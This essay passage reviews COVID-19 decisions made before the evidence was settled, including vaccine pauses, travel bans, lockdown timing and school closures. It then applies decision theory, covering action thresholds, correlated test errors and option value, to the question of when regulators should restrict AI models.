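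The Delta variant weakened the case for delaying second doses. Lopez Bernal, Andrews and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Covid-19 Vaccines against the B.1.617.2 (Delta) Variant*, estimated that one Pfizer dose was about 36% effective against symptomatic Delta and two were 88% effective. Britain had already shortened the gap between doses to eight weeks for people over 50 and other vulnerable groups in mid-May. The schedule was easy to change because clinics could bring appointments forward. The delay harmed patients who were infected while waiting for their second dose, but the policy almost certainly prevented more illness than it caused in the winter of 2021.

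### Pausing two vaccines over rare clots

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on March 11, 2021, after reports of unusual blood clots. Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same four days later. By then the German regulator had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people. It would have expected about one, and chance alone would very rarely produce seven. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and most of the large countries resumed using it within days. Denmark never resumed and dropped the vaccine in April.

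American regulators faced a similar signal on April 13. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed the same kind of clot, with low platelet counts, after about 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Regulators recommended a pause and lifted it ten days later, after confirming 15 cases.

The clotting risk from the vaccine was real. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues, 2021) found that affected patients had antibodies that activate platelets, the cell fragments that make blood clot. Heparin, the usual drug for clots, might make the condition worse. A short pause was useful even if the vaccine went back into use unchanged, because it gave regulators time to warn doctors.

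The pause also frightened people. In a YouGov poll later in March, 55% of Germans and 61% of French respondents considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, both sharply up from February. In Britain, which had kept using it, 77% considered it safe. The pause can't explain all of that difference, because the vaccine was partly British and the French had been more sceptical of it from the start. News of the clots would also have worried people without a pause. In April, the health research group KFF found that fewer than half of US adults were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, compared with about seven in ten for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

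The effect on vaccination is harder to isolate. American vaccinations began to decline around the time of the pause, but by then the people who most wanted a vaccine had already had one. People also seem to have doubted mainly the brands involved, and Denmark went on to vaccinate a very large share of its population with other vaccines.

A few days' pause was reasonable for countries that had few infections and other vaccines to offer. It was harder to justify for older people in places where the virus was spreading fast, because their risk from COVID was much higher and the clots appeared mostly in younger people. From April 7 Britain instead offered people under 30 a different vaccine and kept giving this one to everyone else. Regulators could resume use of a paused vaccine with an announcement, but they had no equally simple way to restore confidence in it.

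### Omicron and the travel bans

On November 25, 2021, scientists in South Africa announced a new variant with more than 30 changes in its spike protein. Cases were rising steeply around Johannesburg, but nobody knew how severe an illness the variant caused or how well vaccines worked against it. Britain restricted travel from six southern African countries within a day. EU countries followed, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries from November 29.

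The warning was right about how fast Omicron would spread, but the travel bans targeted the wrong place. Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, before South Africa announced the variant. The countries that reported it first had good surveillance, but they were not necessarily its main exporters. *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that South Africa accounted for less than 2% of Omicron's spread between countries. The American ban also exempted citizens and permanent residents, who could carry the virus too.

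The travel bans may have delayed some outbreaks by a few days, which had some value while countries were giving booster doses. But Omicron was dominant in Britain by mid-December and in the United States by the end of the month. Southern African countries lost much of their summer tourist season, and South African scientists said the loss of flights threatened their supply of laboratory chemicals. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. If other governments expected the same treatment, they would have a reason to report the next variant more slowly.

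A brief ban was a defensible guess on November 26, but keeping it was much less defensible once the variant had turned up in many other countries. The United States found its first case on December 1 and kept its ban until December 31, while Britain removed the last countries from its list on December 15. Both bans were easy to lift, but neither was set to expire automatically on a fixed date.

### The five decisions compared

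| Decision | Evidence on the day | Could it be undone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish mink cull | Weak on vaccine escape (nine samples); strong on spread from mink to people | No | Antibody effect real but small; industry gone; about 29 billion kroner |
| British restrictions on Alpha | Fairly good: several methods agreed, with moderate confidence | Yes, though lost income and gatherings were not recoverable | Warning confirmed; the wave was still severe |
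| Longer gap between doses | Little direct evidence beyond three weeks, but a wide margin for error | Yes, by moving appointments forward | Successful; Britain shortened the gap as Delta spread |
| AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson pauses | Few cases, but far more than expected for so rare a clot | The pause, yes; the damage to trust, only partly | Risk real but rare; confidence in both brands suffered |
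| Omicron travel bans | Good on mutations and local growth; poor on where the variant already was | Yes, but some bans stayed too long | Little effect on spread; a penalty for the countries that gave the warning |

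## What did waiting for firmer COVID evidence cost?

Waiting in March 2020 alone probably led to thousands more deaths in England, because infections were growing several-fold each week. Longer delays in acting on evidence about symptomless spread, masks and airborne transmission also did harm, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. But governments did harm, too, by keeping some measures, above all school closures, in place too long.

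### The argument in March 2020

On March 17, 2020, John Ioannidis warned in *A fiasco in the making?*, an essay for the health news site STAT, that governments were taking drastic measures on almost no reliable data. Health workers had tested everyone in only one closed population, the Diamond Princess cruise ship, where seven of about 700 infected passengers had died. From those deaths, he estimated that the virus might kill 0.05% to 1% of infected Americans. At the low end, it would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He wanted governments to test random samples of the population repeatedly before committing to months of restrictions.

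Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied in STAT the next day with *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (2020). He agreed that the data were poor but argued that the decision didn't depend on them. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus or what share of them would become severely ill, but multiplying the two gives the number of severe cases, which was already visible in Italy and Wuhan. If doctors were missing most infections, each infection was less dangerous than it looked, but hospitals would still fill up. They would be spared only if the virus had already infected so many people that the epidemic was about to burn out, and results from the countries with the best testing made that very unlikely.

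He also had some evidence that acting early worked. Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020) reports his comparison of Guangzhou and Wuhan. Guangzhou imposed controls early in its outbreak, and its peak demand for intensive-care beds was a hundredth of Wuhan's. The difference is very large, though the cities also differed in other ways.

Lipsitch was right about the decision. To show how small the epidemic might turn out to be, Ioannidis had supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and 0.3% of those would die, which gives about 10,000 deaths. The United States passed that number within three weeks. His range for the death rate was more accurate. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated the rate in England at 1.0% at the start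 of the first wave, the top of his range. But his assumption that 1% of people would be infected was far too low. By December 2020, after two lockdowns, between 8% and 22% of people in each English region had caught the virus.

Ioannidis was also right to want random testing, which Britain's national infection survey began only in late April, after the first wave had peaked. And he was right to ask how long governments could keep such measures going, since few had an answer. But a government could restrict contact and run a survey in the same week, so the need for data was a poor reason to delay restrictions.

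### What a week is worth

An epidemic grows exponentially when each infected person infects more than one other, doubling at a regular interval. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so a thousand infections become about 5,000 after one week and 25,000 after two.

Estimates for Britain in March 2020 fall on either side of that figure. The growth rate in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) implies a doubling every 2.7 days, or nearly sixfold growth in a week. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England were growing by 21% a day. At that rate, cases would multiply by 3.8 during a week's delay.

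The evidence also arrives late. Lipsitch pointed out that patients need intensive care about three weeks after infection. At a three-day doubling time, three weeks is seven doublings, so by the time officials who wait for the wards to fill see today's infections there, an unchecked epidemic is 128 times as large. Low case counts weren't reassuring either, because most places had barely tested anyone. "Either we know there are a lot of cases, or we haven't looked," Lipsitch told reporters at Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus COVID-19 press conference with Marc Lipsitch* (2020).

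### England's first lockdown

The British government advised people to avoid social contact on March 16, 2020, and ordered them to stay at home on March 23. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the order should have come a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, that would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. The Inquiry rejected the argument that the lockdown was a mistake, but thought earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened it or made it unnecessary.

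The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths comes from a model by Knock and colleagues. They divided each English region's population by age and stage of illness, and fitted the model to recorded deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys. When they reran it with the lockdown a week earlier, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The interval around the lower figure runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. With the lockdown a week later, deaths rose to 132,800.

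Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method. They estimated how fast cases grew each day before the March 16 advice took effect, under the advice, and under the lockdown, then moved both changes in growth seven days earlier. In this scenario, there were 34,000 fewer deaths, and the time needed in full lockdown fell from 69 days to 35. The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it looks, because both attribute the slowdown in infections to the government's measures.

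Wood and Wit challenged that assumption in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021). They rebuilt the Knock model, which let the trend in transmission change only at 12 chosen dates, mostly the dates of government announcements. When they instead estimated the timing of changes from the data, and corrected two of the model's time lags, the reproduction number R was probably below 1, meaning infections were already falling, some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for saying how many people an earlier lockdown would have saved. Wood's analysis of death records, *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), also suggested a decline before the lockdown. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* instead put the turning point at the beginning of April, and the dispute is still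 open.

If Wood and Wit are right, official advice and people's own caution had already produced much of the reduction in transmission by March 23. That is a serious objection to the figure of 23,000 and to the claim that only a legal order could have made infections fall, but a much weaker objection to acting sooner, because the advice could also have come a week earlier.

In fact the modellers had moved the voluntary measures forward along with the lockdown, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* explained in February 2026. The Inquiry's executive summary had credited the whole saving to the lockdown. The regulator also objected to the summary's statement that modelling had "established" the number. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the conclusion, which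 he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

Some of the other criticism was less careful. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) relays a complaint by two Oxford academics that the modelling had never been peer reviewed by a journal. A journal had peer reviewed it in 2021, although that is limited assurance, since Surgisphere's data had also passed peer review.

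The first wave was also only part of the pandemic. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not suggest the total death toll would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier. Still, delaying an infection in 2020 helped a good deal, because someone who fell ill in July instead of April could get dexamethasone, and someone who avoided the virus until the spring of 2021 could get a vaccine.

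Britain's later delays had less to do with weak evidence. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented the longer one that began on November 5, and by then ministers had plenty of data and explicit advice. It also criticized the response to the Alpha variant more harshly than the government's own advisers had, finding that ministers waited until infections were critical. Their first stricter rules covered only part of England. The national lockdown should have come sooner, but it took effect 19 days after the advisers' warning, and many primary schools reopened for a single day in between.

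Acting earlier does not always help, though. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Ireland and Northern Ireland, found that starting most of the lockdowns a week earlier would have kept many more people out of hospital. It found no clear benefit from starting the second lockdown earlier, and people were already reducing their contacts before that one began.

### Spread by people without symptoms

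If only people with symptoms can pass on a virus, health workers can contain it by finding and isolating the sick. On January 30, 2020, Rothe, Schunk and colleagues, in *Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* (2020), described a case suggesting that people without symptoms could also spread the new coronavirus. They reported that a businesswoman visiting from China had infected German colleagues while she seemed well. Anthony Fauci, then the leading US government expert on infectious disease, said the paper "lays the question to rest", according to Science Chronicle (2020).

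The researchers had not spoken to the woman. When German health officials did, she described mild symptoms during the trip. *Science* reported the error on February 3, and DW's *Germany* (2020) presented the letter as an example of flawed research spreading misinformation. Gulf News' *How the world missed COVID-19's silent spread* reports that one of Rothe's co-authors recalled a call from the head of Bavaria's health authority, who suggested rewording the report and replacing Rothe's name with those of government scientists, which the co-author refused to do.

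The conclusion turned out to be right. A full investigation of the same German outbreak, published in May, found that at least one person, and possibly five more, had caught the virus from somebody without symptoms. In April, He, Lau and colleagues had estimated in *Nature Medicine* that 44% of transmission happened before the infecting person felt ill.

The letter's critics were right that the woman had symptoms, but her backache did not show that people without symptoms couldn't spread the virus. It removed one piece of evidence that they could, which left the question as open as it had been in January. Officials could easily make the same mistake with an AI model by treating it as cleared once somebody finds a flaw in an alarming test.

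The mistake endangered care home residents. Until mid-April, English hospitals discharged patients into care homes without testing those who had no symptoms. In 2022 the High Court ruled the policy unlawful because ministers had not considered the risk that such patients could infect residents. Knock and colleagues estimate that care home residents accounted for 28% of England's COVID deaths by August 2020. The number of those deaths caused by the discharges is disputed, because staff who worked in several homes also carried the virus between them. But testing the patients, or isolating them for two weeks, would have been a modest precaution against a danger that scientists had been discussing since January.

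### Masks

Early in the pandemic, most Western health authorities told healthy people not to wear masks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its advice on April 3, 2020, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did so on June 5. England required masks in shops from July 24. Officials had good reason to discourage the public from buying medical masks, because hospitals badly needed them. Some also said that masks did not work for the public, though nobody had shown this.

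Later trials suggest that the delay over masks did less harm than the delay over lockdown. A Danish trial with about 6,000 participants found infections in 1.8% of those advised to wear masks and 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It measured only protection for the wearer, not for people nearby. In a much larger trial in Bangladesh, promoting masks in some villages raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections were about 9% lower there than in the other villages, with a confidence interval from no effect to an 18% reduction. Surgical masks seemed to work better than cloth ones.

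A benefit of that size would have justified early advice to wear a cloth mask in crowded rooms, even though the advice would not have stopped the first wave. It would have placed little burden on people, and officials could have withdrawn it quickly.

### Airborne transmission

People breathe out particles of many sizes. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, while aerosols, which are much smaller, can float across a room and build up in stale air. Keeping people two metres apart helps mainly against droplets, while reducing exposure to aerosols takes open windows, air filters and meeting outdoors.

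On March 28, 2020, the WHO told the public that COVID was not airborne. Two and a half weeks earlier, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 53 of them fell ill with confirmed or probable COVID. In July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO acknowledged the possibility that month, but its public guidance did not clearly describe spread through inhaled aerosols until the spring of 2021. Britain was also slow. Campaign images in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) show that the government introduced the slogan "Hands, Face, Space" in September 2020 and added "Fresh Air" only in March 2021, after the deadliest winter of the pandemic.

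Japan acted on much weaker evidence. A preprint on 110 cases estimated that the odds of passing on the virus were 18.7 times as high in closed spaces as in the open air, with an interval from 6 to 58. The estimate was so imprecise that the number itself was nearly useless, but even the low end was a reason to improve ventilation. By March 2020 the Japanese government was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Nobody has measured how many lives similar advice would have saved elsewhere. But it required little money or effort, and waiting a year for the physics to be settled makes little sense for such an easy precaution.

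### Schools

Closing schools in March 2020 was a reasonable guess, because children spread influenza efficiently and nobody yet knew whether they spread COVID the same way. The harms were already clear. Lipsitch, who wanted fast action on almost everything else, called the decision "agonizing" in Harvard Gazette's *Epidemiologist urges U.S. public to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020), because many children depended on school meals and many parents could not work with children at home.

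A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal year's learning. Poorer children lost more, and pupils had not made up the loss by 2022.

School closures reduced infections somewhat. In spring 2020, Sweden kept schools open for younger pupils and taught older teenagers remotely. Parents of children who attended in person had 17% higher odds of infection than parents of those taught remotely, and teachers working in person had about twice the odds of those working remotely. England's November lockdown left schools open and still brought R down to 0.88, compared with 0.68 in the spring lockdown. Knock and colleagues estimated that without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, R would have been about 1.05, high enough for infections to keep growing.

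So closing schools did help, and a few weeks of closure at the height of a wave could be worth the lost lessons. A closure lasting most of a year was much harder to justify, particularly where bars and restaurants had reopened. Yet many large American school districts taught remotely until the spring of 2021, and Uganda did not fully reopen its schools until January 2022.

In Britain, part of the problem was who made the decisions. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing *4 October 2023* (2023), a lawyer for children's organisations argued that the education secretary had been largely excluded from them. Briefly's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports that the Inquiry later found ministers had failed to properly consider the consequences of closures.

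### Starting late and stopping late

Most of the damage from school closures came in the later months, when officials had far better evidence than in March 2020 but did not revise their policies. Critics of lockdowns often cite the closures as proof that governments acted too hastily, but waiting longer at the start would not have prevented that later failure.

The same outdated belief can make officials too slow to adopt some measures and too strict about others. Authorities that thought the virus spread by droplets and contaminated surfaces neglected ventilation and cleaned surfaces excessively. New York closed its subway at night for disinfection from May 2020 until May 2021. In April 2021, the CDC put the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface at generally less than 1 in 10,000.

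Despite its weaknesses, the Knock model suggests that timing matters much more at the start of a lockdown than at the end. In the model, starting a week earlier saved 23,000 lives, while keeping the spring lockdown for two extra weeks saved about 8,300. Ending it two weeks early led to 9,400 more deaths, though the interval included zero. A government that starts early can therefore risk stopping earlier, provided it has planned how to stop. The Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had an exit strategy when they locked down, and an expiry date would at least have forced them to discuss one.

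Denmark handled its schools well, though its later mink cull went badly. It closed the schools in mid-March 2020, a few days before England did. The youngest children returned on April 15, and infections kept falling. Most pupils in England did not return full-time until September.

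## When is it rational to act before confirmation?

Acting on an unconfirmed finding is rational when waiting for confirmation has a higher expected loss than imposing a restriction that may turn out to be mistaken. This can be true even when the finding is probably wrong. A short calculation gives the probability of danger above which acting is better than waiting, and much of the disagreement among economists and lawyers is about the inputs to that calculation.

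### The action threshold

Suppose a regulator thinks a reported danger has probability p of being real, and must either restrict a model now or wait for confirmation. Let A be the loss from restricting the model when the danger is not real, such as the work its customers cannot do in the meantime. Let D be the extra loss from waiting when the danger is real, which is the harm an immediate restriction would have prevented minus the loss the restriction would have caused.

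Restricting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × D. Restricting is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A / (A + D)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, p*. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If waiting by mistake is nine times as harmful as acting by mistake, it is 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, it is 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so a regulator can use the formula without estimating the absolute size of either.

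D is easy to overestimate. It excludes harm that would come after confirmation, because the regulator would act then anyway, and harm that would happen despite the restriction. If attackers can get the same help from a dozen other models, as Anthropic said of the Fable 5 findings, D is close to zero, and even a finding known to be true hardly justifies a restriction.

How strong the evidence must be before a regulator acts depends on the measure. A two-week hold is less disruptive than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. The same evidence may not justify a drastic measure, such as Denmark's nationwide mink cull.

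### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous capability, and that a test detects it in 80% of the models that have it but gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If A is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 10%. Before the test, the probability that a new model is dangerous is 5%, which is below the threshold, so the regulator has no reason to restrict it.

Among 1,000 such models, 40 of the 50 dangerous ones would test positive, and so would 95 of the 950 safe ones. A model that tests positive therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 135). The finding is probably wrong, because false alarms from the many safe models outnumber the real detections. But 30% is three times the threshold, so the regulator should restrict the model. Restricting has an expected loss of about 0.7, compared with about 2.7 for waiting.

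An independent team then runs a second test of the same accuracy on those 135 models. Of these, 32 of the 40 dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 safe ones test positive, so a second positive raises the probability of danger to about 77%. A second negative lowers it to about 9%, just under the threshold, so the regulator should lift the restriction.

The second test comes back negative about 69% of the time. A regulator who followed this rule perfectly would therefore lift about seven in ten restrictions, and critics could call each of those a false alarm. So frequent reversals are poor evidence of bad judgment, provided the regulator does lift the restrictions.

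The 5% starting probability also matters, and for a new kind of model it may be little more than a guess. In this example, one positive result justifies a restriction if the regulator's starting probability was above about 1.4%.

### When two tests share a flaw

The second test was so informative because its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Errors in different tests are often related, since two teams may use the same flawed question set or the same faulty grading software.

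Suppose that half of the first test's false alarms came from a fault that the second test shares, so that those safe models are certain to test positive again. A second positive then raises the probability of danger from 30% to only 38%. A negative second result is also less reassuring than before, because fewer safe models can pass. It lowers the probability to 16%, so the restriction should stay. If the tests share all their faults and always agree, the second one adds no information.

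| Evidence | Probability of danger | Restrict if D is 9? | Smallest D that justifies restricting (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | No | 19 |
| One positive | 30% | Yes | 2.4 |
| Two positives, independent tests | 77% | Yes | 0.3 |
| Positive, then negative, independent tests | 9% | No | 10.7 |
| Two positives, half the false alarms shared | 38% | Yes | 1.6 |
| Positive, then negative, half the false alarms shared | 16% | Yes | 5.3 |

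Reassuring results have the same weakness. If two teams fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, their negative results together provide little more evidence than one alone.

### When the costs are uncertain

After one positive result, the regulator needs to be confident only that a missed danger (D) is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a mistaken restriction (A), as the last column of the table shows. It does not have to show that the ratio is exactly nine, which nobody can do. Britain's vaccine advisers relied on a similar margin for error when they delayed second doses.

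If D could plausibly take several values, the regulator should put the average value of D into the formula, rather than averaging the thresholds that each value would give. For example, if D is equally likely to be 1 or 17, its average is still 9 and the threshold is still 10%. Averaging the two separate thresholds (50% and about 6%) would wrongly give 28%.

A drawback of this rule is that a remote chance of catastrophe can dominate the average. Add a 1% chance that D is 1,000, and the threshold falls to about 5%, the same as the probability of danger before any test. The regulator would then be on the verge of restricting every new model because of a figure that nobody can check. The formula still holds in such a case, but whoever proposes the figure should have to explain where it came from. If the decision changes anywhere within the plausible range, a less burdensome measure is often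 the best answer, because it lowers A.

### What more information is worth

Information is valuable in this framework only if it could change the decision. Suppose the regulator has restricted a model after one positive test and must decide whether to keep the restriction for another period, with the same losses from each kind of mistake. Keeping it without a second test has an expected loss of about 0.7. With an independent test, the regulator can keep the restriction after a positive result and lift it after a negative one, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.6. The test is therefore worth about 0.1, or a tenth of the loss from a mistaken restriction.

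The test that shares half of the first test's false alarms has no value here, because the regulator would continue the restriction whatever the result. A regulator with money for one more study should usually fund one that uses a different method, even if repeating the original would be quicker.

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator can learn just as much, and change course just as easily, whichever option it chooses. But some choices can't be reversed, and restrictions can limit what the regulator learns. For example, the fake Surgisphere data led researchers to pause trials that could have exposed the error.

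### Irreversible choices

Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, which it can't take back. Publication has a value of 10 if the model is safe and −90 if it is dangerous, and the probability of danger is 8%. The expected value of publishing now is 2, so a regulator who had to make a final decision now would allow it.

But suppose the regulator can hold the release for a month and use the time to run the test from the worked example. The delay lowers the value of publishing a safe model from 10 to 9. If the regulator allows publication only after a negative result, the expected value is about 6. Holding the release without running the test would lower the expected value to about 1, so the whole gain comes from learning the test result. If the company could recall the weights, the regulator could let it publish during the test and order a recall after a positive result, which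 would remove most of the reason to wait.

Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified one form of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry did so independently that year. They had in mind decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley now or wait, when the development can't be undone. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally place some restriction on such development.

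Firms face a similar choice when they consider building a factory they could never resell. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how his own concept of option value relates to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on such investments. Their work also supports an argument against early regulation, because complying with a rule can be an irreversible investment too. A power company that installs a scrubber to meet a pollution standard can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

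*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* combines both effects in one model. Irreversible damage favours earlier and stricter policy, while irreversible policy costs favour later and weaker policy. The economist Charles Sims says the second effect is often larger and that political inflexibility is one of its causes. A rule that legislators will never repeal is irreversible in practice, even if the law allows them to repeal it. For AI, this is a stronger reason to delay a permanent licensing system than to avoid a short hold.

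The prospect of better evidence can justify either more or less caution now, even when damage is irreversible. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a possibly toxic product over two periods, with damage that depends on how much has accumulated. Better research in the second period has two opposite effects. Society can adjust its consumption to the true danger later, so it has less need to cut back early ("learn then act"). But a society that expects to respond to evidence will also take larger risks when the news is good, and it may want to cut back early to prepare for them ("act then learn").

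They found that the prospect of better research justifies cutting back early only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. For one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1, and economists often assume a higher value. So for damage that builds up gradually, such as global warming, expecting to learn more can be a reason to do somewhat less today. Publishing a model's weights is closer to Arrow and Fisher's valley, because a single decision removes the option of keeping them private.

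### How strict should a drug trial be in an epidemic?

Drug regulators conventionally accept a 5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. In *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (May 2020), Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate that would minimise expected harm to patients.

They combined a model of an epidemic with a measure of the harm from each kind of error. Rejecting or delaying an effective drug allowed infections and deaths the drug would have prevented. They counted a death as 100 times as bad as an infection. Approving a useless drug left people exposed because they would stop taking precautions. Based on past drug development, they assumed 23% of candidate drugs for infections work. They also assumed the trial would detect an effective drug 90% of the time.

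If 0.1% of the population has the virus at the start and each infected person infects two others, the best false-positive rate for a COVID drug trial is 7.1%, with 242 patients in each arm. If each infects four others, the best rate rises to 17.3%, with 158 patients in each arm. On those assumptions, about 61% of the drugs that passed the trial in the faster epidemic would work, compared with about 84% under the conventional 5% standard.

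The best rate can also be much stricter than usual. It is 1.2% when only 0.01% of people have the virus at the start and each infects two others, because the epidemic is then at such an early stage that researchers have time for a larger trial. An emergency therefore doesn't always justify accepting weaker evidence. That depends on how much harm would happen while researchers gather better evidence.

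The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model leaves side effects out of the harm from a mistaken approval, which is a serious omission for a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take. For a vaccine against a disease as deadly as MERS, also caused by a coronavirus, the best trial under one version of the model has seven people in each arm and a false-positive rate of 79%, which no sensible regulator would accept.

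Chaudhuri and colleagues also recognised that withdrawing an approved drug is hard. They proposed temporary licences of one or two years, during which the manufacturer would have to keep reporting data. The licence would then either expire or become an ordinary approval. Such a licence reduces the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work, and so lowers the threshold for approval.

### The precautionary principle

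The best-known rule for acting under scientific uncertainty is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a modest claim because it rules out only a certainty threshold of 100%, and "cost-effective" allows for A.

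A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. Taken literally, it would justify a restriction at almost any probability of danger, which amounts to treating A as zero.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against the stronger version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His main point was that restrictions create risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids them as well. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A ban on a new drug prevents its side effects, for instance, but patients may die of the disease it would have treated. Likewise, a model that can find security flaws for attackers can usually find them for the people who fix them, so withholding it from both may make computer networks less safe.

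This is a good objection to leaving A out of the calculation, but it doesn't show the threshold should be high. In the worked example, a regulator who fully counts the downsides of restricting should still act on a finding that is 70% likely to be wrong. Sunstein also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list three effects from economics that may support some version of the principle: the irreversibility effect that Arrow and Fisher described, the precautionary effect of preparing early for larger future risks, and ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks with unknown probabilities. Suppose experts' estimates of how many new models are dangerous range from 1% to 10%. A positive test then raises the probability of danger to between 7% and 47%. An ambiguity-averse regulator gives extra weight to the higher figure and restricts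 the model, even though waiting would be better if the lowest estimate were correct.

They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism. A company that wants a rival's model off the market has a strong incentive to call an early finding alarming. A later section covers the separate dispute over how much proof AI rules should require.

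### Do the costs of delay multiply?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend a version of the precautionary principle for risks that spread quickly. They argue that the harm from delaying action on such risks is "often multiplicative", because one failure sets off others, whereas the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive". For example, a fault in an AI system connected to a power grid could spread to other essential services, while extra safeguards would add a fairly steady cost. They argue that regulators should sometimes act on interim safety test results.

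If the weekly harm from waiting grows over time, the probability of danger above which restricting is better than waiting depends on how long confirmation takes. Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm a week if the danger isn't real, and waiting does 1 unit of harm in the first week if it is. If the weekly harm from waiting stays the same, the threshold is 50% however long confirmation takes. If it triples every week, four weeks of waiting do 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units of harm, compared with 4 for the restriction, and the threshold falls to about 9%.

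England's first lockdown is a real example of this, since infections were growing several-fold each week. But Kolt and colleagues argue by analogy with pandemics and other complex systems, and they don't model or measure the harm in the case of AI. Some AI dangers do multiply. A computer worm copies itself, and people who download a model's weights can share them. If a model helps each of a hundred fraudsters steal a little more, the total harm is probably just the sum of the extra thefts. The harm from restrictions can also grow, as when a missed year of school makes the next year's lessons harder to follow.

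They also argue that the case for intervening may weaken with time, because a late measure may no longer work. So a regulator who has waited for certainty has to check whether acting would still help.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and economists who model AI regulation disagree about how that happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, no matter how many people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so it is best to start with a few low-risk sectors and expand later.

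In one illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. This result assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage if things go wrong, and that a short delay loses little when the benefits continue far into the future. When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

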